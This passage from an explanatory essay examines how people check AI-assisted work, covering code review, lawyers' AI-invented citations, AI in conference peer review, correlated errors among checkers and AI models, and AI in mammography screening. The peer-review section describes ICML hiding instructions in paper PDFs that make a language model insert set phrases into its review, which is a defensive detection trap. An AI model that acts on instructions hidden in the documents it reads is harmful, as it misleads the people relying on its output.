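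A sign-off rule gives someone responsibility and the power to stop a change, but it doesn't give them more time. If eight junior engineers each submit 10 AI-assisted changes a week and a proper check takes 27 minutes, the 80 changes need 36 hours of review. Two senior engineers who can each spare 6 hours would have only 9 minutes per change. They could delay most of the work or approve it after a much shorter check. To avoid this, the employer has to free more of their time, reduce the number of changes or require sign-off only for changes that could do serious harm.

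The rule also requires someone to know which changes are AI-assisted. At the company in He and colleagues' study, usage logs and AI labels didn't always match. Of 113 developers who had never used AI according to the logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. If the label brings a delay, engineers have a reason to leave it off. And once 90% of changes carry it, the rule no longer directs senior attention to the unusual cases. A rule based on what the code can damage would avoid these problems, because reviewers can see which part of the program a change affects.

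Requiring approval can still help before the senior reads anything. A junior who expects questions may test her code more carefully and submit smaller changes. The senior may also put in more effort if he expects feedback on his own checking, as people did in the experiments on shared monitoring.

### What a lawyer's signature requires

Sign-off is stricter in law, because courts and professional bodies can punish lawyers who fail to check. In the typical error, a language model invents a court case with a plausible name and reference, and a lawyer cites it in a court filing.

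The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how the association's model rules of professional conduct apply to generative AI. Managers in law firms should set clear policies on its use, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people they supervise meet their professional duties. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Besides reading the final document, supervisors have to arrange training and make sure that staff know the limits of the tools. The opinion is guidance and doesn't bind courts.

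In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister cited five cases that didn't exist in written arguments against a local council. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were invented. The solicitor was in the position of a second-line checker, because he was responsible for the document but had trusted work that someone else had done with AI.

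The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply. In future cases, it would ask whether they had done so. This extends responsibility beyond the person who signed the document to the people who organised the work.

*Johnson v Dunn* (2025), a US federal case in Alabama, shows how a review can introduce an error. One lawyer drafted two court documents, and a partner reviewing them added unverified citations from ChatGPT. The first lawyer then filed the documents without checking the additions. The head of their practice group, whose name was also on the documents, hadn't checked the citations either. The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not sanction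 the firm.

A document with three names on it can look as if it has been checked three times. In this case, the first lawyer had particular reason to trust the citations because they came from a more senior colleague who was supposed to be reviewing his work. A firm could prevent this by requiring someone to check every citation after the last edit, no matter who made that edit.

The break-even rule suggests that this check is nearly always worthwhile. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to look up a case, and an invented one creates 20 hours of work for the firm. Checking then saves time if more than 2 in 1,200 citations are invented, or about 0.17%. Establishing that a real case supports the argument takes longer, but a lawyer can find out whether the case exists just by searching a reliable legal database. The lawyers in these cases did not do this quick check, which would have caught the error.

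### Have sanctions made lawyers check more?

The judge in *Johnson v Dunn* doubted that fines and public embarrassment were enough of a deterrent, given how many cases there were. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI. Many involved people representing themselves, who have no supervising lawyer and no law licence to lose.

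The number of cases can't show whether lawyers check more carefully, because the use of AI has grown too. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 1% contain an invented citation, so courts could find up to 100 such documents. If lawyers file 50,000 the next year and better checking halves the share to 0.5%, courts could find up to 250, more than twice as many. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have started looking up more citations, which would reveal errors they used to miss.

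The judge's argument is therefore weaker than it sounds, though the cases show that some lawyers don't check despite well-publicised penalties. Researchers could test the effect of sanctions more directly by taking a random sample of filings from the same courts each year and looking up every citation. If one court introduced tougher penalties, they could compare the change in its rate of invented citations with the change at similar courts that hadn't. They would need to report law firms separately from people without a lawyer, since only the firms have supervisors whose behaviour the penalties could change.

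## What becomes of scientific peer review when reviewers use AI?

In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Each sends the editor a report with criticisms and usually a recommendation. At a large conference, an area chair does the editor's job for a batch of papers. The chair can read the paper and the reports, but can't see whether a reviewer spent six hours on the proofs or copied a language model's answer. A judge who doubts a citation can look it up, but an editor or chair who doubts a reviewer has no such quick test. If the reviewer used AI, the report is itself AI-assisted work, and the chair is the person checking it.

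A long, specific report used to suggest that the reviewer had read the paper. It is now much weaker evidence of effort, as is a caseworker's polished letter.

Reviewers also have good reason to want help. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that most are unpaid and many are early in their careers. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or just over four each, according to ICLR.

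### How many reviews does AI write?

The best-known estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text. The company classified about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews, submitted in autumn 2025, as fully AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this analysis is not peer-reviewed.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector, EditLens, with a new one on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference:

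| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human text refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true labels, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. The detectors' results differ mostly in how much of the text they attribute to AI. Both sets of results suggest that AI contributed to more than half of the reviews.

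Pangram's detector seems to rarely flag text written without AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the detector flagged almost none of the reviews for ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. But that test can't measure how the detector classifies reviews that a person drafted and AI rewrote, which are the cases on which the two detectors differ.

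The same paper found 58 complaints from authors, each accusing a specific ICLR 2026 reviewer of using AI. The detector had classified 50 of the disputed reviews as fully AI-generated. This is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy than it looks, because authors complain about the most blatant cases, such as reviews with invented citations, and some may have run a detector before they complained.

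Another study, *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), trained a detector on real reviews from 2021 and AI-generated ones, then applied it to later years. According to a survey of such research, *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), the detector flagged about 20% of 2025 reviews at ICLR and 12% at the journal Nature Communications as AI-generated. It labelled all its training examples correctly, but that is weak evidence of its error rate on new reviews. In a biomedical test listed in the same survey, detection tools mistook 82.8% of AI-generated reviews for human ones.

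It is therefore reasonable to estimate that a fifth of ICLR reviews are fully AI-generated, but the true share could be much lower. The figure doesn't apply to science as a whole, since AI researchers probably use these tools more than most other scientists do.

### How do conferences enforce their rules?

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its 2026 reviewers. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

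*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tried to detect reviews written with a language model. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to use both in its review. A person reading the PDF would not normally see the instruction. In tests, the method worked more than 80% of the time with most models. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person also checked every flagged case.

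ICML caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which 506 reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. The conference requires a qualified reviewer to be nominated for each paper, and it can reject the papers of reviewers who break the rules. It rejected 497 papers for this reason.

The 1% is a minimum and can't be compared with the 21% at ICLR. It counts only reviewers who worked under the ban, gave the PDF to a language model and left both phrases in the text. The trap also doesn't measure how carefully they read the paper. A reviewer who studied it for a day and then asked AI to write up their assessment would get the same penalty as one who never opened it.

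The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* predicts that reviewers will remove such watermarks next year. The watermarks can also cause trouble for honest reviewers. NeurIPS, another AI conference, hid similar instructions in its 2026 papers. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* describes how the computer scientist Sören Auer converted a paper to a Word document, saw the hidden text and at first rejected the paper because he blamed its authors for the text. He changed his mind when he found the same thing in a second paper.

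ICLR took a different approach in November 2025. Reviewers could use AI if they disclosed it, and remained responsible for what they posted. The conference used detectors only to select suspicious reviews, and would punish a reviewer only if a chair found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. This resembles the proposal that software projects judge what contributors understand instead of who wrote their code. ICLR's policy treats careless human and AI reviews alike, but it takes more of the chair's time, and a bland review with no false claims will probably pass.

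### Does AI feedback make reviews better?

AI can also comment on a review that a person has already written. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025 by randomly selecting about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system of five language models checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system then sent suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. Area chairs and authors did not see them.

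Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average, and those that reviewers updated grew by 80 words. Authors and reviewers also wrote replies about 6% longer in the discussion that followed.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviews whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result therefore shows that following the advice usually made a review clearer and more informative, but not that 89% of all reviews would improve.

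A clearer review can still contain a poor judgment. The feedback system wasn't designed to suggest new criticisms, and it rarely commented on misunderstandings because it could do so only when the error was certain and it could quote the passage that proved it. The feedback had no significant effect on the average change in reviewers' scores. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the others, but this difference wasn't significant either.

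Even a large change in acceptance rates would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knows which papers deserved to be accepted. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers and disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

The published examples also show how feedback can hide a reviewer's work from the chair. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already had a table of these results, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset. The chair would have learned from the original question that the reviewer had overlooked a table, but can't tell this from the revised one. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only one type of visual task, then added, word for word, two questions the system had written about other tasks.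 The authors got a more useful comment, but the chair would naturally credit the reviewer with the questions.

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed people who had reviewed for the conference. These reviewers found the suggestions relevant and welcomed help with clarity, but they doubted the substance and resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. This fits the experiment, in which most reviewers did not change their text. Their resistance is encouraging if they were defending a considered opinion, but less so if they were defending a misreading, and we can't tell which from their own accounts of their decisions.

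### What did 45 scientists think of AI reviews?

Experts have to assess AI's criticisms one by one to find out whether they identify real problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and from three AI models. Each model received the version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen, with any supplementary files and code, and could make up to five criticisms of it.

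The scientists first rated whether each criticism was correct. They then rated how significant the correct criticisms were, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

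| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models' criticisms were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human reviewer.

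The best human reviewers still made more good criticisms in total, receiving 544 fully positive ratings to GPT-5.2's 259. Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a stricter test for the AI, but it may also have raised the AI's percentages by leaving no room for minor points. The ratings are also partly subjective, since two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would stop a paper that shouldn't be published.

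The scientists often praised the AI for work that people tend to skip. In 28 comments, they mentioned that it had read the code. It found programming bugs, methods that differed from their description in the paper, and data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. In a paper that used neural networks to calculate how electrons behave, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the researchers had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't check code regularly because it takes too long.

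The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI lacked knowledge of a field's norms. It criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis, although researchers at CERN, the laboratory involved, usually keep this material internal. In 37 comments, scientists noted that the AI had described something as missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave its equation.

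An editor can catch the second kind of mistake by searching the paper. The first kind is harder to catch, because the criticism is accurate and only someone who knows the field can tell that it doesn't matter.

### Four people and one AI critique

If AI is good at finding problems but poor at weighing them, a conference could let AI write the critique and ask people to judge how much each problem matters. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tried this on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. One of the original reviewers had rated the paper 3 ("reject"), two had rated it 6 (just above the acceptance threshold), and one had rated it 8 ("accept").

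ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper but did not rate it. Four newly recruited researchers each read the critique and could also open the paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

The new reviewers nearly agree, whereas the original ones were far apart, but this should give a chair little reassurance because all four had read the same list of strengths and weaknesses. Two of them never opened the paper, so they could hardly have noticed anything the AI had left out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the ratings, giving everyone the same starting point, from which they moved only a little. A long list with many points on both sides would draw people towards the middle of the scale.

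There are other explanations. The paper may have been borderline, in which case the new ratings are closer to the truth. The original reviewers gave their final ratings after the authors had replied to criticism, while the new group saw no reply. Wang and colleagues also chose this paper partly because its reviewers had disagreed so much, so the ratings of four new reviewers would probably have been closer together even without AI.

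Four ratings are too few to distinguish between these explanations. If reviewers work independently and each has an 80% chance of giving this paper a 5 or a 6, all four will do so 41% of the time (0.8⁴) without any anchoring. If the chance is only 50%, all four will do so 6% of the time, and the result would look more suspicious. Nobody knows which figure is right for this paper. The two people who opened it both gave the paper a 5, while one of the two who didn't gave it a 5 and the other a 6, so comparing the pairs doesn't settle the question either.

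More people rating the same critique wouldn't solve the problem, because they would all share its influence. Researchers would have to vary the critique. For each of many papers, they could give some people an AI critique that stresses the strengths, others one that stresses the weaknesses, and others only the paper. If the ratings followed the critique, that would be good evidence of anchoring.

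The study also did the reverse, giving ChatGPT the four original reviews without their ratings and having it estimate each rating. It estimated 6 for the review that had given a 3, and flagged that review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. A chair could respond to this gap by asking the reviewer for better reasons. The gap could also mean that the AI is lenient, since it gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique, while people who read the same critique gave it a 5 or 6. The area chair who saw all the material rejected the paper, as the conference had.

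### What does an editor gain and lose?

People argue for AI help partly because reviewers are scarce. Wang and colleagues compare having four people write full reviews with having two write full reviews and two judge an AI critique. If a full review takes four hours and judging a critique takes one, human work falls from 16 hours to 10. All four people in their study found judging the critique easier than a normal review, although one thought it reduced the quality of their work. People save the most time when they don't open the paper, but that is also when the AI's choice of points influences them most.

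AI can also find technical errors that people don't have time to look for. In Kim and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 82% of these as correct.

However, editors ask several people to review a paper because they notice different things. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and found that about 3% of the pairs made the same point when both reviewers were human, compared with 21% when both were AI. An editor who replaced one of three people with an AI would lose little of this variety, since the AI raised 27% of another reviewer's criticisms and a second person raised 26%. But three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, so an editor who replaced all three people would lose more than half of them.

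Unlike an editor who makes this choice deliberately, a chair whose reviewers use AI without saying so doesn't know how many human opinions are left. If each paper has four reviews and the AI-generated ones are spread at random, Sem-Detect's estimate that 5% of reviews are fully AI-generated implies that about 1% of papers have two or more. EditLens's estimate of 24% of reviews implies that about 24% of papers do. On those papers, two reports that make the same criticism may look like two people agreeing independently when similar models wrote both.

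AAAI avoided this confusion in 2026 by adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews were better, by every measure they could construct, than those of well-paid experts whose work both editors and authors had judged unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated preferred the AI's on five of seven criteria.

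Even if King and Worthington are right about individual reviews, an editor who collects three excellent reports from similar models may still have something close to one opinion. A labelled AI review offers most of the benefit of using AI, especially for code and statistics, without this loss of independence, provided that the human reviewers submit their reports before they see it.

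## When is a second opinion independent?

A second checker, whether a person or an AI model, helps only by catching errors the first one missed, so its value depends on how often both miss the same errors. This frequency is simple to calculate once someone has measured how strongly their misses are related.

### The chance that both checkers miss

Suppose a junior doctor misses 20% of the bleeds on head scans, and the senior who reads the scans after her also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the bleeds get past both doctors. If they always miss the same bleeds, 20% get past both, and the senior catches none that the junior missed.

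Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Let X be 1 when the junior misses a bleed and 0 when she finds it, and let Y be the same for the senior. Their miss rates, m₁ and m₂, are the averages of X and Y. Both doctors miss a bleed only when X × Y is 1, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of X × Y. This equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which measures how far X and Y vary together. The covariance is the correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no variable with average m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). The chance that both miss is therefore:

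m₁m₂ + r √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

With both miss rates at 20%, the square root is 0.16, and the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Bleeds that both miss | Junior's misses that the senior catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The senior finds 80% of all bleeds in every row. A hospital that tested each doctor separately would see no difference between the rows, although both doctors miss three times as many bleeds at a correlation of 0.5 as at zero. To estimate r, the hospital has to test both doctors on the same scans.

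Misses can be correlated even if the two doctors never meet. Suppose 10% of bleeds don't show on the scan, and each doctor independently misses one in nine of the others. Each doctor then misses 20% of all bleeds, and both miss about 11%, a correlation of 0.44. A third reader would catch few of the bleeds that both miss, but a better scanner might reveal more of them.

Other sources of dependence are easier to change. Even if the two doctors didn't train together or use the same AI model, their models may have been trained on similar data, or both doctors may rely on a referral note that omits the patient's fall. The senior doctor may also see the junior's answer before he forms his own. Hiding her answer removes only this last influence. Two doctors who read the same faulty note in separate rooms can still make the same mistake.

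### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have tried to get independent opinions from software by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

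Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and the published test statistic implies that this would have happened only about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

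Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in knowledge. To test whether three points lay on a straight line, some programmers checked whether the points formed an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the distance between the teams had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

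The experiment used one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the method disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper claimed only that several versions may be less reliable together than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

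*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the trial cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

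One mistake caused most of the failures. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages. A few other failures arose because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which shows that a shared specification can mislead people or models that have nothing else in common.

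Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 times, compared with 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A majority vote can correct a program's mistake only if most of the group doesn't share it.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A hospital might give its juniors one company's AI model and its seniors another's, hoping that the two will fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers.

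Some of the excess arises because models, like people, are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. The models' characteristics also mattered. On these questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with better models sharing more of their errors. A hospital that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

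Later studies confirm that changing the supplier may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI models that judge other models' answers, found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models from the same family did not clearly share more errors than other models when they estimated unfamiliar quantities.

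Correlations of this size greatly reduce the value of a panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so the panel was worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

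Adding weaker models can make a panel of AI judges more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On one test, adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a judge that makes too many mistakes is of little use even if its mistakes are different, and more independence did not always make the majority's answer more accurate.

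The correlation can look even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, and contrasted this with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. The comparison is imprecise because the people answered different questions, and surprising outcomes raise the correlation by making almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

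A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so some model had the correct answer in about nine-tenths of the cases where the majority failed. A lawyer would learn more by looking up the law when the models disagree than by counting votes, although 15 models may disagree so often that she has to look up a lot.

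These studies measure correlations between models. They don't show how often two people who each use an AI model make the same mistake. Their errors will be as correlated as the models' errors if both people accept what their models write, but the correlation may be much lower if they look up the evidence.

### Can another model find what the first one missed?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Song then compared reviews by Opus 4.6, without access to the earlier conversation, with reviews by models from other companies.

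One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%). A program determined what counted as a match.

Of 150 errors, Claude matched 56 and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common, so together they missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54. The formula for joint misses then implies a correlation of about 0.31. The second model helped, but the pair missed more errors than two independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have.

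The benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare the two, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 matched 76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The 56.7% figure is also uncertain. The matching program could count an error as found when a reviewer pointed to the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked its results by hand. It could also miss correct findings, especially in English, because it compared their wording with Korean descriptions. Of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison, 20 were in English, which may explain part of the mixed pair's lead. Other combinations of the same reviews matched as few as 44.7%.

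An unfamiliar reviewer also makes its own mistakes. About 9% of the other models' false alarms seemed to reflect gaps or biases in the models' own knowledge, and most of these wrongly claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Someone has to spend time dismissing such claims, and an inexperienced person might believe them.

### Who should judge first?

The order of work also affects independence. People usually work fastest when they see the AI's answer first, because the software can direct their attention to a suspicious spot. But they may then look less carefully elsewhere, as the students did when they inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked.

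The person can instead record their own answer before looking at the AI's. They can still change their mind afterwards, for better or worse, but a supervisor can see what they first thought. They also keep some practice in doing the work unaided.

A third possibility is for the person and the AI to work without seeing each other's answers, and for someone to reconcile the differences. Hopkin suggested something similar in 1982. He questioned the assumption that designers should give each function either to a person or to a machine, and thought there might be advantages in having both perform the same functions "in parallel independently wherever possible". His reasons were safety, the origins of errors, attention and the practice of skills. He proposed this for research and reported no test of it.

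Experiments don't yet show that working blind is always much better. In Cymek's image searches, pairs found almost as many targets when the second inspector could see the first one's marks as when the marks were hidden. But the visible and hidden marks were tested in separate experiments, and people may respond differently to an AI's marks than to a colleague's. The four scientific reviewers who all gave similar ratings after reading the same AI critique are a reason for caution, but the group is too small to be conclusive.

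Working blind takes longer, but how much longer depends on who gives the second opinion. Suppose a radiologist needs 5 minutes to read a scan unaided and 3 minutes if she sees the AI's answer first. For 100 scans, seeing the AI's answer first takes her 300 minutes. If she judges each scan first and then spends half a minute on the AI's answer, she needs 550 minutes. If she and the AI work blind and disagree on 10 scans, which take 4 minutes each to resolve, the total is 540 minutes. The total rises to 1,040 minutes if a second radiologist replaces the AI.

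These numbers are invented, but they show why employers are tempted to replace the second person with a machine. Breast screening programs have tested this replacement on a large scale.

### What happened to the second reader in breast screening?

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Germany, the two radiologists read it independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

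This system still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70 to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. If two readers missed cancers independently, each would have to miss more than half of them to produce these rates (0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.29). More plausibly, many of the missed cancers were hard for anyone to see or had not yet appeared on the image.

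The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's summary of the trial. MASAI therefore removed most second readings but gave the remaining reader help from the software.

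*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44%. But a higher detection rate does not by itself show that screening misses fewer harmful cancers, because some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next routine test.

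Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published this comparison. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
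| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that the new system was not much worse, but only weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using AI found roughly 74 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have become interval cancers in the two years after screening. Finding them early may still have helped the women, but we need longer follow-up to know how much.

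A more accurate second opinion can make up for some lost independence. This may explain the result, even though a radiologist who sees the AI's marks is less independent than a second radiologist working alone. Suppose, with invented rates, that two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. The joint-miss formula then gives 8.8% of cancers missed by both. If a machine that misses only 10% replaces one reader, the joint miss rate falls to 8%, even if the correlation rises to 0.5. MASAI did not measure the correlation between the software's misses and the radiologists'.

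The German PRAIM study tested an arrangement closer to having the radiologist judge first. Its software labelled some examinations as normal from the start. For others, it gave a warning only if a radiologist had judged an image unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious. Among about 463,000 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalling a similar share of women for further tests. But radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Two people still read every mammogram, so PRAIM shows what AI can add to double reading but doesn't show whether it can replace a reader.

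The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested more directly whether AI could replace one or both radiologists. Two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results until a consensus conference. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone found 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04).

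This supports replacing one of the two readers with AI if the other works blind and radiologists discuss the cases that either flags. It is weaker evidence for a clinic in which the remaining radiologist sees the AI's marks first. The radiologists in the study also knew that a colleague was reading the same images. A radiologist who was the only human reader might work more carefully, or might come to rely on the machine.

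None of the three studies compared different orders of work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging results across trials of such different arrangements, and this seems right. A hospital that copies MASAI's staffing also needs to copy its rule for double reading, because the trial did not test omitting the second reading of high-risk images.

Gommers also said that MASAI "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether software can replace the second reader.

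### Two people and one face-recognition system

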